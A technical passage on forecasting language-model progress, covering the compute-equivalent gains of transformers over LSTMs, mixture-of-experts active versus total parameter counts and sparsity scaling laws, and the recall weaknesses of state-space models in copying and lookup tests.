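The widening gap follows from the shape of the two curves. Suppose the old design has coefficient k₁ and exponent a₁, the new one has k₂ and a₂, and both have the same irreducible loss. If the new design reaches some loss with C operations and the old one needs C′ to match it, their reducible losses are equal:

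k₁C′^(−a₁) = k₂C^(−a₂)

Solving for C and dividing C′ by the result gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C′/C = (k₁/k₂)^(1/a₂) × C′^(1 − a₁/a₂)

The first factor is constant, and the second equals 1 if the exponents are equal. If a₂ is larger than a₁, the gain keeps rising as long as both curves hold. The gain can start below 1, as it did in speech, where the older design performed better at first.

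With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, for example, the gain is proportional to C′^0.2, so it grows tenfold each time the old design's compute rises 100,000-fold. That increase cuts the old design's reducible loss by 60%, and the new design achieves the same cut with a 10,000-fold increase. The next table applies the formula to the measured exponents for speech and to those that Gundlach and colleagues found for text.

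| Case | Old exponent | New exponent | Rise in old design's compute for a tenfold larger gain | Rise in new design's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 0.08 | 0.10 | 100,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Speech | 0.167 | 0.197 | 3.7 million-fold | 370,000-fold |
| Text | 0.067 | 0.093 | 3,800-fold | 380-fold |

The exponents for text differ by only 0.026. This difference makes the gain ten times larger for every 380-fold increase in a transformer's budget, though it looks negligible on a graph of loss.

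A gain of this kind can also make a single invention look like steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, describes a hypothetical case in which developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only build bigger models. Measured against LSTMs, their methods would seem to improve every year.

### The comparison on text

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4, a collection of web pages. Both designs used the same tokenizer, passages of 128 tokens, and 40 training tokens per parameter. They chose 40, which is more than the optimal number, so that no run would stop before reaching the best loss for its compute. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. For each design, they tested eight learning rates at 11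 model sizes, then fitted a rule for choosing the rate at any size.

Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer LSTM, following a 2017 study that found one layer competitive in models of around 10 million parameters. They also tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse at every size and had a lower exponent.

The LSTM needed more compute than the transformer to reach the same loss, and the gap grew as the loss approached the irreducible 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to get within 3.4 of that floor and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. At the compute typical of notable models in 2017, the fitted curves give a gap of about 77 times.

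The first two figures agree well with the formula. Reducing the loss above the floor from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 98 times the compute on the LSTM's curve and about 27 times on the transformer's, so the gap should widen by a factor of 3.6, from 7.9 to about 28. However, these models are very weak, with total losses of 5.3 and 4.4, or perplexities of about 200 and 81. Even the figure of 29 probably involves some extrapolation, because the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ operations (by C = 6ND), and the fitted curve reaches 2.5 above the floor at nearly 10¹⁸.

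To see whether later refinements also changed the slope, Gundlach and colleagues trained a "retro" transformer with four components typical of 2017. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093 and well above the LSTM's 0.067. Most of the change in slope therefore came with the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

### Extending the curves to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute they associate with notable models in 2023. They estimated that methods had become 3,360 times as efficient as the LSTM at that scale. They divided this total as follows, with shares calculated from the logarithms of the gains because the gains multiply.

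| Source of gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% | Extrapolated from the experiments |
| Better division of compute between parameters and tokens | 3.7 | 16% | Calculated from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% | Smaller experiments and other papers |

The figure of 352 comes from comparing an LSTM that divides its compute optimally between parameters and tokens with a transformer that follows Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 advice, which called for too many parameters and too few tokens. If both designs divide their compute optimally, the figure rises to about 1,300. So if the curves are right, 352 understates what the architecture alone contributed.

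"Everything else" consists of a gain of about 2x from mixture of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues took from other papers, and about 1.3x from the refinements they tested. Those refinements had looked more valuable when tested individually. The original way of encoding positions needed 1.44 times as much compute as a newer one, and a newer activation function gave a gain of 1.17x. Multiplying the separate estimates for the four retro components predicted a combined gain of 3.55x, but the measured gain from reverting all four together was only 1.33x. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that components work best with others of their own generation, so removing one from a modern design makes it look more valuable than it is.

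They compare their total with an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), who surveyed published language models and found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The unexplained factor of 6.5 could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or errors in the extrapolation. At 10¹⁶ operations, all the same advances might yield only a 20-fold gain.

The difference is smaller when measured in loss. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, the LSTM curve predicts a loss of about 3.2 and the retro transformer's curve about 2.7, or perplexities of roughly 25 and 15. A forecaster relying on LSTMs would have overestimated the loss by about half a unit. LSTMs would need hundreds or thousands of times the compute to reach the transformer's loss.

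### How reliable the estimate is

The estimate depends on a very long extrapolation. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times that of the largest transformer run in the experiment. The LSTM curve has to be extrapolated much further, because an LSTM would need more than 10²⁴ operations to match a transformer with that budget, over ten million times as many as in any LSTM run by Gundlach and colleagues.

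Over such distances, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations to its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Holding the coefficients fixed instead gave a range from 17 to 2.16 million, but that test exaggerates the uncertainty because it also changes the losses in the measured region.

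Revisions to the paper show the same sensitivity. They barely changed the results for small models but roughly halved the total gain for large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites figures from an earlier version, in which the measured gap was 28 and the estimate for 2017 was 91. Those figures are now 29 and 77. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for the ICML conference in 2026 gives a total gain of 6,930, compared with 3,360 in the current version.

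The LSTM baseline may also be poorly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that more thorough tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's curve. In one of their tests, a small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the dropout that earlier researchers recommended and 5.9 without dropout. On the fitted LSTM curve, reducing the loss by that much takes about eight times the compute, which is as large as the whole gap between LSTM and transformer at the easier of the two thresholds. Gundlach and colleagues used the better setting, but other settings that nobody has found may lower the loss further.

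The LSTMs also differed from the transformers in ways that have little to do with memory. The largest LSTM had one layer and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. About 94% of its parameters were in the vocabulary, and only 1.2 million were in its recurrent part. The largest transformer had about 16 million parameters outside the vocabulary, spread over 16 layers with residual connections. The training signal passed back through only 32 tokens in the LSTM, while the transformer could learn from all 128.

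The transformer's better handling of long texts cannot fully explain the gap either, since 128 tokens is a short passage and Kaplan and colleagues' LSTMs kept pace with transformers early in a passage. Some of the advantage probably comes from depth, residual connections and other parts of the transformer's design. This fits the speech experiments, in which Droppo and Elibol gave their LSTMs several layers with residual connections. The transformer's gain grew much more slowly with compute there, although the difference in data could also explain that.

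Stanić and colleagues, however, found evidence that a model with recurrent memory need not improve more slowly with compute than a transformer. They replaced the attention in an otherwise standard transformer with a simplified LSTM whose gates depend only on the current token, which lets much of the work run in parallel. With equal GPU time, the standard transformer had lower perplexity at every budget from 6 to 96 hours. But the LSTM model improved faster, and extending both curves put the crossing point at about 50,000 hours. Measured in operations, it had already overtaken the transformer at around 2 × 10¹⁸. The crossing in GPU hours is a 500-fold extrapolation, and the experiment used books rather than web pages.

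Results from newer recurrent networks strengthen that suggestion. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) found a way to train adapted LSTMs in parallel and reached perplexities comparable to those of transformers at 7 billion parameters. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that another descendant of the LSTM follows its own power laws.

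## Mixture of experts and the meaning of a parameter count

The switch from LSTMs to transformers changed how fast loss fell with compute, but in both designs each parameter required about six operations per training token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most parameters require far fewer, because each token uses only a few of the sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. A forecaster who uses 671 billion as N in C = 6ND overestimates the training compute 18-fold.

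### How the router works

Most mixture-of-experts language models are transformers in which a layer has many feed-forward networks instead of one, plus a small router that selects among them.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives the details for one such model. Of its 61 layers, the first three are ordinary. Each of the other 58 has 256 routed experts and one shared expert that processes every token. The router stores a list of numbers eᵢ for each routed expert and compares it with the token's current list, u:

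sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ)

The dot is the multiply-and-add comparison that attention also uses, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token. Dividing each of their scores by the sum of all eight gives the weights gᵢ, and the layer outputs

u + F_shared(u) + Σ gᵢFᵢ(u)

where Fᵢ(u) is the output of expert i, and adding u makes this a residual connection. In a smaller example with four experts, of which the top two run, scores of 0.80, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.20 select the first two experts, with weights of 0.57 and 0.43.

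The weights also let the router learn. Choosing the top few experts is all-or-nothing, so training cannot adjust the choice gradually. But each score also multiplies an expert's output, so a small change in the score slightly changes the prediction. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* that this trains the router only indirectly, since it adjusts the weights of the chosen experts and not the choice itself.

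Routers also need a balancing rule. Without one, a few experts may receive most of the tokens, get most of the training and so attract still more tokens. Earlier designers added a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but too strong a penalty makes predictions worse. DeepSeek-V3 balances the load mainly with a bias bᵢ for each expert. The router picks the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ but calculates the weights from sᵢ alone. After each training step, a program lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises the bias of underused ones by the same amount. In the example with four experts, if the second expert is overloaded for 20 steps, its adjusted score falls to 0.58 and the third expert takes its place.

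DeepSeek compared the two balancing methods in a model with 229 billion parameters. Replacing the penalty with biases lowered the loss only slightly, from 0.656 to 0.652 bits per byte of text. The score on a programming test rose from 40.2% to 46.3%, while the score on a broad exam-style test fell from 68.3% to 67.2%.

The idea of combining experts dates back to at least 1991. Clark and colleagues credit Noam Shazeer and colleagues with popularising it for large-scale training in 2017. Shazeer's group conjectured that a router must send each token to at least two experts to learn. The Switch Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2021, sent each token to only one. It reached more than a trillion parameters, over five times as many as GPT-3 had a year earlier. A plot of parameter counts would have shown a large jump, with no similar jump in computation per token.

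### Memory and computation

The settings in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* imply that most of the model's 671 billion parameters are in its experts. If each expert consists of the usual three matrices, each 7,168 by 2,048, it has about 44 million parameters. The 58 mixture-of-experts layers contain 14,906 experts, which hold about 656 billion parameters. A token passes through nine experts in each of these layers, or about 23 billion parameters in all. Attention, the vocabulary and the first three layers account for most of the other 14 billion active parameters.

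Active parameters determine the computation in both training and use, while total parameters determine the memory, because any expert may be used for the next token and the system has to keep them all available. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1,300 gigabytes. A dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, would take up 74 gigabytes for the same computation per token.

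DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active count,

C = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

With the total parameter count, the formula gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations, which lies between the two results.

The training time confirms that the lower figure is right. Pretraining took 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by that time gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per GPU, a plausible speed at about a sixth of the chip's peak in 8-bit arithmetic. Using the total parameter count would give 6.2 × 10¹⁵, about three times the peak.

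The gap between total and active parameter counts has since widened. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a model with 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones. DeepSeek reports 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). The last two columns of the table show training compute, calculated from each count using C = 6ND.

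| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations, active count | Operations, total count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.3 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | over 32 trillion | over 9.4 × 10²⁴ | over 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

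DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total parameter count overstates its compute 33-fold. Total counts can also rank models in the wrong order by training compute. Kimi K2 has about 50% more parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but took about 9% less compute to train. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but 600 billion fewer total parameters.

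The largest open-weight models are bigger still. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and its successor, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has the same total. At two bytes per parameter, either model takes up 5.6 terabytes. The *Kimi K3* launch announcement (2026) recommends running the model on at least 64 linked accelerators.

### A scaling law with two sizes

If most parameters are idle at any moment, a forecaster needs to know how much the idle ones help. Clark and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained 168 transformers with between 1 and 512 experts in each routed layer. They found that loss followed a law with two variables, the active parameter count N and the number of experts E:

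log L = a log N + b log E + c (log N)(log E) + d

The full version replaces E with a corrected value that levels off at very small and very large numbers of experts. For the best of the three routing methods tested, a = −0.082, b = −0.108, c = 0.009 and d = 1.104, with base-10 logarithms.

The term with c makes the benefit of experts depend on the model's size. For a fixed N, the slope in log E is b + c log N. This slope is −0.027 for a model with a billion active parameters, so ten times as many experts reduce its loss by about 6%. With 100 billion active parameters, the slope is −0.009 and the reduction is only 2%.

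Clark and colleagues also calculated an effective parameter count, the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss. With 128 experts per routed layer, a model with 5 million active parameters matched a dense one with 55 million. The next table applies their full formula to larger models. The total parameter counts are rough and assume that half of the feed-forward networks have experts, as in their experiments.

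| Active parameters | Total parameters | Equivalent dense model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 43 billion | 3.8 billion |
| 10 billion | 430 billion | 24 billion |
| 100 billion | 4.3 trillion | 160 billion |

Neither the active nor the total parameter count predicts performance well alone. In the first row, the active count understates the equivalent dense size nearly fourfold, and the total count overstates it 11-fold. The two counts together predict performance much better. Clark and colleagues could still predict loss from total parameters and computation per token when they changed the number of experts per token or the share of layers with experts.

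According to the formula, the benefit disappears at 937 billion active parameters for the best routing method and at 83 billion for the simplest. The simplest method has no trained router and assigns each token to an expert by the token's number in the vocabulary. It still beat dense models at the sizes tested, so part of the benefit comes from having more parameters and doesn't depend on a trained router.

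These limits are not reliable forecasts. The largest models in the study had 200 billion parameters in total but only about a billion active ones, so the limit of 937 billion is extrapolated from far smaller models. Every model, regardless of size, trained on 130 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply that this is too few even for a 10-billion-parameter dense model. Clark and colleagues expected the limits to rise with more training text. Jakub Krajewski and colleagues varied both the amount of text and the size of the experts, and concluded in 2024 that mixture-of-experts models' advantage over dense ones grows with scale.

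### Sparsity under a fixed budget

Later researchers made sparsity a variable in its own right. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, define it as the share of parameters that a token does not use:

S = 1 − N_active/N_total

DeepSeek-V3 has a sparsity of 0.945 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro one of 0.969. Sarkar and colleagues, who work at Amazon, trained models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total, then fitted

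L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ N^γ G^η)

Here N is the total parameter count and D is the number of training tokens. G is the width of an ordinary feed-forward network divided by the width of one expert, so a larger G means smaller experts. The first three terms have the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' law. The last two are penalties for leaving parameters idle, and only the final one shrinks as the model grows. Sarkar and colleagues left the largest models out of the fit, and the formula predicted the loss of those models with a typical error of 0.008.

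A sparser model does worse than a denser one with the same total parameters and training text. But it needs less computation per token, so for the same compute a developer can build a larger model and train it on more text. In Sarkar and colleagues' fits, the lowest loss at every compute budget came at the highest sparsity in their data, about 0.98. As sparsity rose, the best model had more total parameters and fewer active ones. They report that Abnar and colleagues found the same trends in 2025.

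Under the published coefficients with G = 4, a model that leaves 95% of its parameters idle has a predicted loss of 1.72 at 10²¹ operations, compared with 1.84 for a model that leaves half idle, if each is at its best size. The less sparse model would need about 3.7 times the compute to match the sparser one. At 10²⁴ operations the predicted losses are 1.28 and 1.33, and the less sparse model would need only about 2.4 times the compute. The advantage shrinks because sparsity adds a fixed amount to the loss at any scale, 0.27 for the sparser model and 0.20 for the other, while the benefits of a larger model and more text diminish.

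This calculation extrapolates well past the experiments, and Sarkar and colleagues say the data do not determine most of the coefficients individually. Different combinations could fit the measured losses about equally well but give different results at 10²⁴. The formula is therefore better evidence that sparsity helps at ordinary experimental sizes than that its advantage will fade.

Sparsity and the two parameter counts do not fully describe a mixture-of-experts design. Sarkar and colleagues first fitted a law without G and found that its coefficients changed substantially with the size of the experts. In their runs, loss fell as they split the experts more finely, up to G = 4, and then levelled off. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* could not have shown this, because its experts were all as wide as ordinary feed-forward networks. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in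 Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) adds the division of computation between experts and attention as a variable. The best ratio changes as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.24(1 − S)^0.21, where S is the share of experts left idle. The exponent is about 0.21 with half the experts in use and 0.13 with 5% in use. A ratio tuned on a small model is therefore wrong for a large one, by an amount that depends on sparsity.

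### Equal operations and equal hardware

Comparing models by operation count favours sparse designs, because it ignores the memory needed to store idle parameters and the time needed to move data between experts. A large model's experts are spread across many GPUs, so tokens have to be sent to the right GPUs and back. Small experts also involve smaller matrix multiplications, which use a GPU less efficiently.

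Sarkar and colleagues therefore also compared designs given the same hardware for the same time, in one case four servers with Nvidia B200 GPUs for five days. When only operations were counted, the best design for a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ operations had a sparsity of 0.985. But the servers could not complete that many operations in five days with any design sparser than 0.96. The best design for the hardware was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than at a sparsity of 0.985. On the fitted curve, that is about the improvement that one and a half times the compute would give.

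They then trained models with up to 250 billion parameters to check the method. The designs ranked in the opposite order when compared by loss for a given amount of hardware instead of loss for a given number of operations. Memory can also constrain the choice of design. Sarkar and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which adding experts kept improving loss at equal computation per token, so the available memory set the practical limit on the number of experts.

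The compute-equivalent gain from mixture of experts will be higher when measured in operations than in GPU hours. The size of the difference depends on the machines' networking and memory.

### Whether the gain grows with scale

Researchers disagree about whether the advantage of mixture of experts shrinks or grows in larger models. It shrinks according to Clark and colleagues' law and the coefficients that Sarkar and colleagues fitted, but Krajewski and colleagues found that it grows. Gundlach and colleagues applied their borrowed figure of 2x at every scale.

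Theory gives some support for a constant gain. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives an upper bound on a model's error. The bound falls with the amount of data at the same rate as for a dense network, with the active parameter count in place of the total. If real models followed the bound, experts could change the level of the scaling curve but not its slope. However, extra experts only raise this bound, by making routing harder to learn, whereas in experiments they reduce loss, so the bound evidently leaves out whatever makes them useful.

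Company reports do not settle the matter because they measure the effect of several changes at once. Moonshot AI says Kimi K3, which uses 16 of 896 experts per token, is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into ability. It attributes this gain to the combined effect of new forms of attention and residual connection, greater sparsity, and better data and training methods.

At the scales researchers have tested, a mixture-of-experts model typically performs as well as a dense model trained with a few times as much compute. That is well below the gains that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for the transformer. Ignoring this gain would have caused a moderate error in predicting loss from compute. Confusing total with active parameters causes a much larger error in predicting compute from parameters, which is an earlier step in the forecast.

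### Total parameters and stored knowledge

The best reason to keep counting total parameters is that they seem to matter for how many facts a model can recall. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares four base models tested in the same way. Its benchmarks include TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions, which ask factual questions without giving the model any text to consult, and MATH, which consists of competition math problems.

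| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | TriviaQA | NaturalQuestions | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 72 billion | 71.9 | 33.2 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 236 billion | 80.0 | 38.6 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 82.7 | 41.5 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 82.9 | 40.0 | 61.6 |

The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2.5. DeepSeek-V2 has over three times as many parameters in total but does less than a third as much computation per token. It scored 8 points higher than Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA and 11 points lower on MATH. Across all four models, factual scores roughly follow the total parameter count and have little relation to the active parameter count, while MATH scores follow neither.

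A plausible explanation is that a fact takes up space but needs little computation to retrieve. An expert that handles mainly medical text could store medical facts without adding computation when the model processes other text. Experts specialise to some extent. When *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compared three kinds of text, some experts received a much larger share of the tokens from one kind than from another, especially in the model balanced by biases. Solving a competition problem, by contrast, takes many steps of computation, and idle parameters don't contribute to those steps.

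The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the companies trained on different text. Qwen2.5's training text may have contained more mathematics and fewer obscure facts. The relationship also flattens among the largest models. DeepSeek-V3 has 266 billion more parameters than Llama 3.1 but scores about the same on TriviaQA and slightly lower on NaturalQuestions. A cleaner test would train several models on the same text, with equal active parameter counts and different total counts, and measure factual recall directly. Clark and colleagues trained models this way, but their scaling laws predict average loss, which does not separate remembering facts from other kinds of prediction.

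## State-space models and abilities that loss does not show

Average loss can also fail to show how well a model uses the text it is given. Developers took an interest in state-space models, modern relatives of the recurrent network, because they need far less computing power than attention does to handle long texts. These models reach about the same loss as transformers of similar size, but some cannot reliably find a phone number in a list that appeared earlier in the text. A forecast for such a model could predict the loss correctly and still be wrong about this ability.

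### How the recurrence works

A state-space model carries a fixed-size memory, h, from token to token. In the basic version, x_t is the input at token t, y_t is the output, and

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t

y_t = C h_t

A, B and C are tables of parameters. A determines how much of the old memory carries over, B determines how the new input enters the memory, and C determines how the output depends on the memory. If the memory is a single number, with A = 0.9 and B = C = 1, the inputs 1, 0 and 2 give memories of 1, 0.9 and 2.81.

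The same 2.81 comes from adding up the inputs directly, with a weight of 1 for the latest, 0.9 for the one before it and 0.81 for the one before that. In general,

y_t = CB x_t + CAB x_(t−1) + CA²B x_(t−2) + …

The weights are the same at every position, so a computer can calculate them once and then work out all the outputs in parallel. This kind of weighted sum is called a convolution. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, note that the computation it needs grows with N log N for a text of N tokens, whereas the computation for attention grows with N². An LSTM can't work out its outputs in parallel this way, because its gates at each step depend on its previous output. A state-space model goes back to the step-by-step form when it generates text.

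With fixed weights, a name fades from memory as fast as a comma. If A = 0.9, either one loses half its strength in about seven tokens. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, makes the effective A, B and C depend on the current token, a mechanism called selection. The model can set A close to 1 and B close to 0 at a filler word, which leaves the memory almost unchanged, and raise B at a name.

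Selection rules out the convolution, but training can still run in parallel. Writing b for the new input B x, two successive steps give

h₂ = A₂(A₁h₀ + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)h₀ + (A₂b₁ + b₂)

which has the same form as one step. A GPU can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and get through 1,024 steps in ten rounds.

Newer designs use the memory as a table of associations. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) writes out one of them, Kimi Delta Attention. Without its forgetting gate, the update is

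S_t = S_(t−1)(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

where S is the table, k and v are a key and a value like those in attention, I is the table that leaves a list unchanged, and β is between 0 and 1. If k has length one, looking up k after the update returns 1 − β times the old value plus β times the new one. A table with keys of 128 numbers can keep at most 128 pairs completely separate. Beyond that, the pairs interfere with each other.

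### Memory and computation in long texts

During generation, a transformer stores the keys and values of every earlier token. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the storage per layer in a model with 7 billion parameters. An attention layer with 32 heads of width 128 stores 8,192 numbers per token, or 16 kibibytes at two bytes each. The recurrent layer stores 30 tables of 96 by 192 numbers, however long the text.

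| Length of text | Attention layer | Recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|
| 68 tokens | 1.06 MiB | 1.05 MiB |
| 32,768 tokens | 512 MiB | 1.05 MiB |
| 1,048,576 tokens | 16 GiB | 1.05 MiB |

In many transformers, several heads share keys and values, which would cut the attention figures here to a quarter. The break-even length would then rise from about 68 tokens to about 270, but the attention figures would still grow with sequence length.

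The attention layer also needs more computation per token as the text gets longer. To generate a token after 32,768 others, it has to use each of 268 million stored numbers once. The recurrent layer needs only two or three million multiplications to update and read its tables, however long the text is.

### Why a fixed memory cannot copy everything

The saving has a price, which Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, derive by counting. Suppose a model reads a random string and then has to repeat it. Once it has finished reading, everything it has kept about the string is in its memory. A memory of b bits has 2^b possible states, and each state leads to one output. The model can therefore copy at most 2^b different strings correctly. There are D^L strings of length L from an alphabet of D symbols, so

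share of strings copied wrongly ≥ 1 − 2^b / D^L

A model with 10 bits of memory, for example, has 1,024 states for the 17,576 possible three-letter strings, so it can copy at most 5.8% of them. The formula for this limit does not include the number of parameters, so adding parameters without enlarging the memory cannot raise the limit.

A transformer avoids the limit because its stored keys and values grow with the text. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that finds the earlier occurrence of the last n symbols and outputs the symbol that followed. It makes mistakes only if some sequence of n symbols occurs twice in the string. For a random string of L symbols from an alphabet of size D, the chance of that is below L²/D^n. With 1,000 random letters, the bound is 8% for n = 5 and about 0.0005% for n = 8.

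The counting argument alone does not predict that copying will fail on texts of ordinary length. One of Merrill and colleagues' recurrent layers has 8.8 million bits of memory, in principle enough to store more than 500,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces a layer that uses this memory for exact copying.

### Copying and lookup experiments

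Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers learned the task from about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba needed. In another test, models trained to copy strings of up to 50 symbols had to copy longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length, while the transformers' accuracy fell gradually. One transformer, with a position encoding designed for the task, copied strings of 1,000 symbols almost perfectly.

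The models had to find a short sequence in a longer string and output what came after it. Mamba succeeded at every length tested when the short sequence was given before the string, since it could ignore everything that did not match. When the sequence was given after the string, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training, because it has difficulty storing a whole text when any part of it might matter later.

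Jelassi and colleagues then compared existing language models, the Pythia transformers and Mamba, at sizes from about 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families were trained on the same text, the Pile, with the same tokenizer. At a given size, Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity. But in phone books of 70 or more names, the smallest Pythia model found the right number more often than the largest Mamba model. Someone ranking the models by loss or parameter count would have expected the opposite.

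The gap also appeared in ordinary question answering. The two 2.8-billion-parameter models did about equally well on short paragraphs, but Mamba's score fell faster as the paragraphs got longer. This is weaker evidence than the phone-book test because each comparison used only 50 questions.

### How an average hides a missing ability

Arora and colleagues measured how much recall contributes to loss. They trained 17 models on the Pile and picked out tokens that a model could predict by looking back at earlier text. If a text has already mentioned "Tim Rice", for instance, the next "Tim" makes "Rice" likely. They counted a token if it completed a pair of tokens that had occurred earlier in the passage but at most 1,250 times in the training data. Such tokens made up 6.4% of the text. The table gives perplexities for three of the models. Two of them, RWKV and Hyena, do not use attention.

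| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 360 million | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 351 million | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 358 million | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |

On recall tokens, the transformer typically assigned the right answer a probability of about one half, and RWKV about one quarter. That is a difference of 0.66 in loss, but these tokens are so rare that it adds only 0.04 to the gap in average loss. RWKV was slightly better on all the other tokens, which reduces the net gap to about 0.03. A gap that small would give a forecaster no reason to suspect a missing skill.

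Recall accounted for 82% of the average gap between the models without attention and transformers. Size did not make up for weaker recall. A Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 3.43 on recall tokens, worse than the 2.41 of a transformer with 70 million.

Earlier tests had missed the problem. Each text in them required only one lookup and used a vocabulary of fewer than 50 symbols, and models like Hyena had passed them perfectly. Real text requires many lookups at varying distances. Arora and colleagues prove that, to do this, the models they studied need to get wider as the text gets longer, while a transformer does not. Those models combine tokens using fixed weights, so the result does not carry over directly to Mamba, which has selection.

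### The Nvidia comparison at 8 billion parameters

Small experiments do not show whether scale would solve the problem. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, a Mamba model and its faster successor, Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion parameters. All three used the same 1.1 trillion tokens and the same training settings. They then trained a transformer, a Mamba-2 model and a hybrid on 3.5 trillion tokens. The hybrid had 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 feed-forward layers and only 4 attention layers.

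| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five common-sense and science tests, 3.5 trillion tokens | 68.1 | 70.6 | 70.7 |
| MMLU with five examples, 1.1 trillion tokens | 46.3 | 29.2 | not reported |
| MMLU with five examples, 3.5 trillion tokens | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| Longest phone book handled reliably, 3.5 trillion tokens | about 4,000 tokens | about 1,000 tokens | about 5,500 tokens |

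MMLU is a broad exam with four options per question, so random guessing scores 25%. After 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored barely above that, 17 points behind the transformer. But when the researchers removed the lettered options and scored the text of each answer instead, the two models were about level. Mamba-2 had evidently learned the material but could not yet connect it to the right letter. With about three times as much data, the gap on the standard version shrank to 1.4 points.

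More training data improved phone book lookup much less. After the shorter training run, Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes when the phone book reached about 500 tokens. After the longer run, Mamba-2 still failed beyond about 1,000 tokens. The wrong answers usually had several digits in the right places, as one would expect if the entries interfere with each other in memory. Giving the models the name to look up before the phone book helped but did not solve the problem.

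The gaps on MMLU and lookup looked alike at 1.1 trillion tokens, but scale closed only the MMLU gap. A forecaster who expected both gaps to last, or both to close, would have been wrong about one of them.

### Lower loss for the same compute

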